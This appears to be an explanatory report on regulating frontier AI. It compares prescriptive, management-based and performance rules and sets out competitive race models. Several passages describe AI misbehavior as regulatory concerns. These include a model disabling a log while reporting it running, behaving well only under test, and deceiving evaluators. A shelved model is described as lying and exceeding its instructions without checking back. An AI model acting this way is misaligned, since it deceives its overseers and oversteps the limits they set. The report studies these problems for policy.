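# Minimum Rules and Performance Standards for the Behavior of Frontier AI Models

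## What is the difference between a minimum rule and a performance standard?

Frontier AI regulation is the law governing the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. One of its aims is to stop corner-cutting, which here means omitting or shortening safety work to release sooner or spend less than rivals. Lawmakers can require every developer to take the same steps, such as testing each model before release. They can also set a result that a model has to achieve, such as a maximum rate of some harmful behavior, and let developers decide how to achieve it. A single requirement can be both a minimum rule and a performance standard, because the two terms describe different aspects of a requirement. However, people often present them as rival options, using "minimum rule" for the first approach and "performance standard" for the second.

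### Basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets the bar at matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced systems. Regulators cannot easily rank models by capability before they exist, so laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The EU presumes that a model belongs in its top category above 10^25 operations, a tenth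 of California's figure. Independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. They wrote it with 5 to 15 companies in mind, but they warn in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models may pass the EU threshold within a few years, so the legal category could come to include many models that are not at the frontier.

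The developer is the company that trains the model, not a business that builds a product on it. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties.

Alignment is how far a model's behavior matches what its developers and users legitimately intend, including when no one is monitoring it. Developers increasingly write those intentions down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the EU Code commit to supplying a specification of this kind. Without one, a regulator can hardly judge whether a model has departed from those intentions. According to the law firm BCLP, the Code lists misalignment with human intent among the possible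 sources of systemic risk, the EU's broad term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. SB 53 uses a narrower term, catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or put it in a situation where lying would help it finish a task and record how often it lies. A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it assesses and reduces severe risks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The practice is mostly voluntary, though some jurisdictions have begun to require it.

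### What a rule governs

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by whether the regulator intervenes when an organization plans, acts or produces outputs. A prescriptive rule, which the paper calls technology-based, specifies the action, such as using certain equipment or following a set procedure. A performance standard specifies the output and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule applies to planning, and requires the firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them, follow the plan and revise it.

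Regulators can control the safety of meat in very different ways. They could order every plant to cook to a set temperature, or cap the bacteria in the finished product. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture instead chose a management-based approach, which required plants to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, pick the points where they could control them, and set their own limit for each point, with a procedure for checking it and correcting any deviation.

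A US National Academies committee that included Coglianese later added another distinction. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the committee's 2018 study of high-hazard industries, separates rules that target one cause of a problem from rules that target the problem as a whole. Combining this distinction with the one between actions and results gives four types of rule.

| | Governs actions | Governs results |
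|---|---|---|
| Targets one cause | Prescriptive: install a particular type of valve | Performance-based: keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| Targets the whole problem | Management-based: analyze risks and run a safety program | General duty: keep the workplace free of recognized hazards |

Not everyone uses the labels this way. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, reported that "performance-based" traditionally describes rules that specify outcomes, but that some people now apply it to requirements to run a safety management program. So a legislator who promises performance-based regulation of AI could mean a cap on dangerous failures or a duty to write a plan, and complying with one is very different from complying with the other. "Prescriptive" is ambiguous too, since a management-based rule also prescribes planning and doesn't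 let a firm substitute another activity.

Disclosure duties, which are prominent in SB 53, fall into different categories depending on their purpose. Coglianese and Lazer treat a duty to publish information as an elementary form of management-based regulation if it is meant to make managers attend to the harm their firm may do. If it is meant to better inform the public, they treat disclosure as the goal itself, which a regulator can pursue with either a prescriptive rule or a performance standard.

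### How exact the rule is, and whether firms may exceed it

A rule that governs a result can be precise or loose. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) gives two examples of performance standards for vegetation beside railroad track. One requires the railroad to keep plants from becoming a fire hazard or obstructing visibility. The other requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the distance with a tape measure, but deciding whether plants are a fire hazard takes judgment, and two inspectors could disagree.

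Rules about actions vary in the same way. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from broad principles to exact rules. One of their examples of an exact rule is a duty to evaluate frontier systems for dangerous capabilities by following a set protocol. A duty to "test adequately" would govern the same action but fall near the broad end. Regulation at that end is called principles-based regulation: the law states a duty, such as taking reasonable care, and regulators or courts later decide what it required in a given case.

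Whether a requirement is a minimum is a separate question. A minimum rule, or floor, binds every covered firm and leaves each free to do better. Most performance standards are floors. A plant can emit less sulfur dioxide than its limit allows, and a firm can score 99 on a test with a pass mark of 90. Required steps are usually floors too. SB 53 lists what a developer's transparency report must contain and encourages disclosures that go beyond industry best practice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the EU Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

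Some rules set an exact requirement rather than a minimum. If a regulation requires a hazard sign in a certain color scheme, a firm cannot exceed the requirement, and a different sign is a violation. Other rules set a minimum for a group. US regulators set a fuel economy figure for the average across an automaker's fleet, so the company has to meet it but any one car does not. A standard for AI models could also apply to an average, though that would be an odd choice for deception, because one honest model does not make up for a dishonest one.

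The same question arises between federal and state governments. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. Complete preemption bars states from adding any rules of their own, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state rules.

Confusing these questions does the most damage when a law mandates evaluation. A law that requires developers to test each model before release is prescriptive, and it is a floor, since a developer may run more tests than the law demands. It is not a performance standard, because it sets no passing score. A developer whose model fails every item still complies by running the test and filing the result. If the legislature adds a pass mark and forbids the release of models that fall short, the law also contains a performance standard. In a halfway arrangement, the developer chooses the pass mark. SB 53 and the EU Code both work roughly like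 this, with companies writing thresholds or acceptance criteria into their own frameworks. This is management-based regulation, even if the framework contains many numbers.

A performance standard does not always leave a firm much freedom. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of nuclear plants, where a broad safety standard may come with strict instructions on how to model the plant's safety. Those instructions can bring back the rigidity of a prescriptive rule. Coglianese also notes that when only one known method achieves the required result, requiring the result gives a firm no more choice than requiring the method.

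### One concern, four rules

Suppose a legislature worries about models deceiving the people who oversee them. A model working on a long software task might switch off a log and report that the log was running, or it might behave well only when it detects a test. SB 53 already covers part of this problem. It requires developers to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers' frameworks to cover the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use. A legislature that wanted to go further could draft the rule in at least four ways. None of the wordings below comes from an existing law.

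A prescriptive rule might require the developer to run a named set of 1,000 deception scenarios on the final version of the model before release and send the full logs to the regulator. An inspector would check the logs and confirm that the tested model is the one on sale. The developer would breach the rule by skipping the test, running only 900 scenarios, or testing an earlier version. The inspector wouldn't have to judge whether the model is honest, which makes the rule easy to enforce but also means that a model that lies in 400 of the scenarios would pass. Real rules about testing are often less exact. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes an EU Code provision that requires companies to evaluate models with at least state-of-the-art methods that minimize deception by the model during the evaluation. That provision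 also governs an action, but an inspector would first have to decide what the state of the art was.

A **management-based rule** could require the developer to identify the ways its model could deceive its overseers, write a plan for detecting and reducing such deception, follow the plan, and review it every year. An inspector would read the plan and then the records. Coglianese and Lazer describe a similar system for meat plants, in which US inspectors may review a plant's hazard plan and all related records, and may take their own samples. The plant needs no approval in advance, but it is in violation if the plan lacks a required element or if contaminated food leaves the plant. An AI developer would be in breach if it had no plan, left out a required part, or skipped a step in the plan.

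It is harder to police whether the plan was any good. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the safety measures are good enough, whatever the framework contains. Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent compliance audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 set no particular standards for developers' plans, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under such a law, a developer may be able to comply by faithfully following a thin plan.

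A **numerical performance standard** might allow the model to deceive its overseer in at most 1 percent of scenarios in a test that the regulator administers. The inspector checks the score and can ignore the developer's training methods and paperwork. A score of 1.1 percent is a breach even if the developer took every conceivable precaution. The standard still involves a good deal of prescription, because someone has to define deception, choose the scenarios and decide which tools the model gets.

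A deception score is also only a prediction of how a model will behave after release, which is what the regulator cares about. Coglianese and colleagues distinguish performance that a regulator can measure directly, such as smokestack emissions tracked by a continuous monitor, from performance that the regulator has to predict. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes the prediction less reliable. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that an AI-assisted braking system can take the same test as any other brake, but that a general-purpose model has so many uses that a uniform performance test is much harder to apply.

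**Broad duty.** *The developer must take reasonable care to prevent its models from deceiving the people who oversee them.* An inspector has little definite to check before something goes wrong. After an incident, an investigator would reconstruct what the developer knew, what precautions its rivals were taking and what a better precaution would have cost. The developer is in breach if a court or regulator finds that its care fell short. A developer that takes reasonable care has complied even if its model turns out to be deceptive. If the law instead required developers to *ensure* that their models do not deceive, it would be a loosely worded performance standard, and the deception itself would be the breach. The National Academies are wary of relying on penalties after the event, because firms may underestimate their liability and bankruptcy limits what they can pay. They warn that such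 penalties may be unacceptable as the only control on catastrophic harm.

Two imaginary developers would fare differently under these rules. Developer A runs all 1,000 scenarios, and its model deceives in 40 of them. Its plan allows release below 5 percent, so it releases the model. The regulator's own test also gives a rate of 4 percent. Developer A has satisfied the prescriptive and management-based rules but breached the numerical standard. Developer B skips the required scenarios and writes no plan, but its engineers have found a better training method, and its model deceives in only 2 of 1,000 scenarios in the regulator's test. It has met the numerical standard but breached the other two rules. Under the duty of care, Developer A's compliance depends on whether release at 4 percent was reasonable, which it may not learn until a court decides. Developer B probably took enough care but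 has few records to prove it.

A legislature can combine these approaches. Coglianese and Crum favor management-based regulation for AI, but they would accept a fixed requirement where the risk is well specified. For example, the law could require a chatbot to respond with information about a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions on self-harm. A deception law could combine the 1,000 scenarios, the plan and the 1 percent cap, and both developers would then violate it.

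## Why might competition lead developers to cut corners, and how would each kind of rule change that?

A developer pays for its own safety work and bears the delay, while other people receive much of the benefit, so even a company with no rivals would have a reason to skimp. Competition adds another reason, because a developer that spends two extra months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Researchers have studied this pressure with simple mathematical models, which help show what it depends on and where a rule could relieve it. The models cannot predict what any real company will do.

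### Races to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

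µ determines how much a shortcut helps a team win. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes who wins if µ is 10 but lets the least capable team beat the most capable if µ is 0.5.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But with *n* teams, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the reduction raises the chance of disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams keep reducing safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, they never start. When *e* = 1 and µ = 1, two teams each settle at a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2.

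Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
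| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

In a single race to the finish, a law that made developers reveal their capabilities could increase the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Newer work on ongoing competition suggests the opposite. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. In one pattern of play, tied firms both pause if they are slightly above the threshold but race if they are far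 above it. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in a similar setting that racing can go on forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. A firm that will hold back only as long as its rival does must be able to see what the rival is doing. Ongoing competition describes frontier developers better than a single race does, because they release models repeatedly and watch one another closely.

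Armstrong and colleagues do not include a regulator in their model, but one can be added. If a minimum rule forces the two teams that each settled at a safety level of 0.5 up to 0.8, their scores fall by the same amount, so each still wins half the time. The chance of disaster drops from 50 to 20 percent, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Both teams would prefer the rule, although neither would have moved to 0.8 alone. This is the basic argument for a minimum rule that binds every competitor.

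### When regulation does harm

The model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) is less favorable to regulation. In each round of a race, developers either follow safety procedures or ignore them. Safe developers pay a cost. Unsafe ones work faster, take a larger share of each round's revenue, and are more likely to win the large prize at the end. But unsafe developers may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned, and they earn nothing for any round in which an inspector catches them. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, developers tend to adopt the strategies of those doing better.

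When the prize is large and close, the outcome depends on two thresholds for *p*, the chance that constant unsafe work ends in a setback. Both thresholds depend on *r*, the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. Two unsafe developers share the prize as two safe ones would, but they reach it *r* times as fast and each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group are therefore better off safe if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*r*. However, an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behavior spreads only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*r*). If unsafe work is 50 percent faster, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

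When the risk from unsafe work is above 0.78, developers work safely without regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all be better off working safely but tend to slip into unsafe work, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, the extra speed is worth the risk, and a rule that slows everyone down lowers average payoffs. If the prize is far off, developers usually end up working safely without regulation, but Han and colleagues find that over a range of lower risks they are too careful and weaker monitoring would raise welfare.

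These conclusions depend heavily on measuring welfare as the average payoff of the developers in the race. Han and colleagues also consider setbacks whose harm the racers share, but a disaster caused by a frontier model could kill people who had no stake in the prize. If those people are left out, the race model implies that a developer that accepts a 30 percent chance of ruin to work 50 percent faster should not be regulated. Counting them would lower the threshold of 0.33, perhaps by a lot. The warning applies best to risks that developers bear themselves, such as the failure of a product.

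Regulation helps in a wider range of conditions when there are more competitors, because it takes only one unsafe developer to beat a group of safe ones in a short race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarizes a related result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed.

People in laboratory versions of the race behave somewhat as these models predict. In one such game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces from work by Domingos and Han, an unsafe move advances a company 1.5 steps instead of 1 but adds to its risk of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's previous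 move. This is weak evidence about AI developers, because volunteers in a game have much less at stake than a company's board, but it suggests that a minimum rule matters most for companies trying to catch up.

### Fines and liability in a two-developer game

The rules can be compared using a simple game in which two developers each choose to be careful or hasty. The table gives invented profits for each outcome in billions of dollars, with Developer A's first.

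| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A is hasty | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

A developer earns 2 more by being hasty, whatever its rival does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if the rival is careful, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival is hasty. Its haste also reduces the rival's earnings by 4. Both developers therefore choose haste and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had been careful.

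Suppose a prescriptive rule requires certain steps before release, and inspectors catch a developer that skips them with probability *q*. A fine *F* deters haste if *qF* exceeds $2 billion. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than $4 billion, and if they catch a tenth, more than $20 billion. California's SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. A regulator can deter haste more easily if it can block a release until the developer completes the missing steps, because the developer then saves no time by skipping them.

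The legislature could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose haste raises the chance of a serious accident from 1 to 5 percent. A penalty *L* after an accident then adds 0.04*L* to the expected cost of haste. This outweighs the $2 billion gain from haste only if *L* is more than $50 billion. A company that can pay at most $30 billion expects to lose only an extra $1.2 billion, so it is not deterred, and even a $500 billion penalty would not change that. A duty of reasonable care works slightly better, because a careful developer owes nothing even if there is an accident. The expected cost of haste is then 0.05*L*, so the penalty must exceed $40 billion to deter it, which is still more than this company can pay.

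Steven Shavell analyzed this weakness in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability works well when firms understand their risks better than a regulator does, and that it is cheaper to run because courts act only after harm. He thought safety regulation works better when firms could not pay for all the harm they might do, or might escape a lawsuit. Both sides of his argument apply to frontier AI, because developers know far more about their models than any agency, but the worst accidents could cost more than any company owns, and victims might struggle to prove which model caused the harm.

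Shavell showed in another 1984 paper that it can be best to combine regulation with liability, and to set the regulatory standard lower than would be best without liability. In the game, the threat of a $30 billion judgment already provides $1.2 billion of the $2 billion expected penalty needed. An expected fine of a little over $0.8 billion would supply the rest. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine therefore has to be just above $1.6 billion, whereas without liability it would have to be above $4 billion.

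### Shortcuts that inspectors cannot see

So far the game treats haste as a single choice that an inspector can detect. In practice, only some safety work, such as running a required test, leaves a clear record. An outsider can hardly tell whether engineers spent a week or an hour on a strange result, or whether a manager moved the best alignment researchers to a product launch.

Suppose that $1.2 billion of the gain from haste comes from skipping steps that inspectors can check and $0.8 billion from cutting corners they cannot see. A fine now makes a developer complete the required steps if *qF* exceeds $1.2 billion, which is easier to achieve than before. But no fine for skipping those steps removes the $0.8 billion gain from cutting hidden corners, so both developers will follow the rule and keep cutting them. If the hidden corners also account for two fifths of the damage to the rival,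 each developer ends up with $5.2 billion, which is more than the $4 billion they earned without a rule but less than the $6 billion they could have had.

A minimum rule might even lead developers to do less of the work that a regulator can't observe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied workers whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, if the few researchers who would investigate a model's odd behavior must also run the required tests, developers have more to gain by neglecting the investigation. This doesn't always happen, because a test may reveal a problem that then takes little extra work to investigate. A regulator choosing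 which steps to require should therefore find out whose time each one would take.

A management-based rule can make some of the hidden work visible. If a developer's plan commits it to investigating every unexplained result and recording what it finds, an inspector can check whether it did so. A plan without such commitments would leave that work hidden.

A performance standard instead penalizes a bad result, whichever shortcut caused it. Suppose a careful developer's model has a 10 percent chance of failing the regulator's deception test and a hasty developer's model has a 60 percent chance. Failure costs the developer *P*, through a fine or a delayed release. Haste adds 0.5*P* to its expected costs, so a *P* above $4 billion deters both the visible and the hidden shortcuts. Liability for harm also covers both, for the same reason. But with a standard, the regulator can act before anyone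 is hurt, and a large company can pay a $4 billion penalty. The standard works only if the score reflects the hidden work, because a developer that can raise its score without improving the model has a new shortcut.

### What buyers can see, and which rivals the law can reach

Economists have another argument for minimum standards, which applies even without a race. Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) considers markets where buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, so the price reflects average quality and the best sellers earn too little and leave. A minimum standard can help by removing the worst sellers, especially if buyers care a lot about quality and sellers can provide it cheaply. Leland also warned that an industry that writes its own standard may set it too high, to keep competitors out. In AI policy, people more often worry that companies would set the standard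 too low. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues that companies that may benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them.

A minimum standard can also affect companies that already exceed it. Uri Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, modeled two firms whose buyers can fully observe quality. The firms choose different levels of quality to avoid competing on price. A minimum standard forces the worse firm to improve, and the better firm improves too, to stay ahead. The quality gap still narrows, so price competition increases, and a well-chosen standard leaves all consumers better off. But Tommaso Valletti (2000) found that a minimum standard lowers total welfare when firms compete on quantity instead of price.

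Leland and Ronnen both deal with quality that buyers want. A business that hires an AI agent wants to know whether the agent lies about finishing its work. It has much less reason to pay for a small reduction in the chance that the same model helps someone start an epidemic, because nearly all of the harm would fall on others. The economics of quality standards therefore supports minimum standards for ordinary reliability more directly than for catastrophic risk, where the stronger arguments are the race between developers and the harm to outsiders.

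This assumes that the law binds every serious competitor. If it binds only Developer A in the game, A earns 2 instead of the 4 it would have earned without the law, and its hasty rival, B, earns 8. Safety may not improve much, since customers who switch to B will be using a model developed with less care. A government can cover more competitors by applying its rule to every model sold in its territory, wherever the developer is based. The rule would still not apply to foreign companies that sell only elsewhere, and it would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download.

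A country that restrains only its own developers loses much less when luck plays a large part in who wins the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between racing and a moratorium. The advantage of racing against a rival that has paused is (1 − *s*)/σ, where *s* is the safety level of the racing country, which the paper sets at 0.85, and σ is the amount of technological uncertainty. If the two countries are evenly matched, the formula implies that the one that pauses has an 18 percent chance of winning when σ is 0.1 and a 43 percent chance when σ is 0.5.

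### How developers describe the pressure

Some of the best evidence that developers feel competitive pressure is in their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release might raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards could do less to reduce it. Before lowering them, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision.

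The last condition limits the damage. Two companies with the same provision could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to keep its own stronger than the other's. A company with no commitments is a bigger problem, since OpenAI would only have to exceed that company's safeguards. A legal minimum would limit how weak those safeguards could be.

Anthropic's policy changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not unconditionally commit Anthropic to the latter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change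 to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the responsible ones lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement. For example, it cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

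Anthropic's policy now contains two commitments to delay that depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, and lasts only as long as it believes its lead is significant. Under the second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor near that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them before going ahead. It makes no such commitment for a close race against a careless rival, where models of competition predict the most corner-cutting, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. This approach resembles that of the simulated developers in Han and colleagues' model who are safe as long as their rivals are.

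These documents show that both companies planned for competitive pressure, but not that either one weakened a particular safeguard because of it. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A company that wants to drop a burdensome promise also has an interest in blaming its rivals. ARI goes further, claiming that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own commitments over two years, though ARI is campaigning for binding federal rules. Competition can also lead developers to adopt safeguards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

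### Developers that held back

Developers sometimes slow down even when no law requires it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models were involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later. It then stopped new model training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported, and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, by several weeks. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28. Anthropic, its main rival, kept going. Only days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

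A clearer case came on September 28, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. The model had failed OpenAI's own performance standard.

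This is evidence that competition doesn't always lead developers to cut corners, but restraint was probably easier than usual here. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it already had a new model to sell. Customers would also have noticed the faults, and few businesses want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. In the game above, a developer that would lose more than $2 billion in business by releasing such a model would choose to be careful even without a rule. We can't assume the same for faults that customers cannot see or that mainly endanger other people.

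Anthropic followed on November 30 by pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Such a pause costs a company sales but does not in itself stop training or internal use. Anthropic's chief executive announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposed principles for AI legislation. He wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

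## When should a requirement be specific, and when general?

A law could require developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, or it could list the exact tests they must run. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of these two kinds of law, calling the exact kind a rule and the broad kind a standard. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Lawmakers work out the details of a rule in advance but leave those of a standard to a court or regulator to decide after someone has acted. A performance standard with a number in it, such as a 1 percent cap on deception, is therefore a rule in Kaplow's sense.

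Detailed rules usually take more work to write than broad duties, because someone has to find the right answer in advance. Broad duties take more work to apply, because each firm has to work out what the law requires and each court has to decide whether the firm got it right. So a detailed rule is worth writing if people will use it often. Millions of people drive every day, for example, so it makes sense to set a speed limit rather than argue about what speed is reasonable on each trip.

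Suppose a detailed testing rule costs $5 million to write and $50,000 to apply to each model, while a duty to "test adequately" costs $500,000 to write and $500,000 to apply. The detailed rule saves $450,000 per model, so it recovers the extra $4.5 million it cost to write after ten models. If six developers each release four models a year, they release ten models in five months. But if testing methods change so fast that the agency must rewrite the rule every four months, the broad duty is cheaper. With so few developers, a detailed rule has to stay useful for a while to be worth its cost.

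Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires, which favors rules. This matters a lot for catastrophic risk, because under a general standard a developer could first learn that its precautions were inadequate from a lawsuit about the disaster. Court decisions can gradually clarify a broad duty, but a handful of developers would produce few cases.

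### Choosing the level of detail

Schuett and colleagues recommend choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement. They first ask what the upper limit on its specificity should be. A specific rule makes sense if experts understand the risk and know what behavior would reduce it, and if companies badly need certainty. It may also make sense if companies would interpret a broad duty in their own favor.

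They then ask who should fill in the details: the legislature, a regulator or a standards body (an organization, such as ISO, that writes voluntary technical standards). The best choice is whoever knows the subject, can update the text quickly and shares the law's aims. A standards body dominated by industry may know the subject but prefer lenient requirements, so a regulator should delegate to it only if the regulator can supervise the result.

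Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper. Their answers for five of them are:

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policy | General | Developers, under a regulator's supervision |
| Model evaluations | General | Developers, with independent testers involved |
| Security | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
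| Reports on models and incidents | Specific | Regulators |
| Channels for reporting ordinary software flaws | Fairly specific | Mostly regulators |

A capability scaling policy is an early kind of safety framework. The developer names the capabilities that would require extra safeguards, and promises to test for them and to pause if it can't provide the safeguards. Schuett and colleagues propose that the law require such a policy and describe its main parts, but not set the thresholds, because experts disagreed widely about which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities.

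An evaluation protocol fixed in law might miss an ability that a better tester would find. Testers have to draw out a model's full abilities by giving it tools, finding good prompts or training it further. The best way to do this differs between models, and a company's own staff usually know their model best. The law could still list the kinds of capability to test for and require developers to take the results into account when deciding on release.

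Security rules can be more specific, because governments have long experience protecting secrets from spies. Their experts could help protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run the model without its safeguards. Reporting rules can be even more specific, because it is fairly clear what information a government needs, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it.

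Schuett and colleagues advise governments to start mostly with broad duties, supervise developers closely, build up expertise quickly, and add specific rules as good practice becomes clearer. For example, a developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. This supervision would address the weakness that Kaplow identified, because a developer could find out what its broad duty means before release instead of being left to judge its own work.

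### Do the assumptions still hold?

Schuett and colleagues gave this advice in 2024 and based it on seven assumptions, labeled A to G. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong.

- **A: Risks are poorly understood and changing fast.** This is still true. In 2026 OpenAI took a week to discover that its models were involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic said its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

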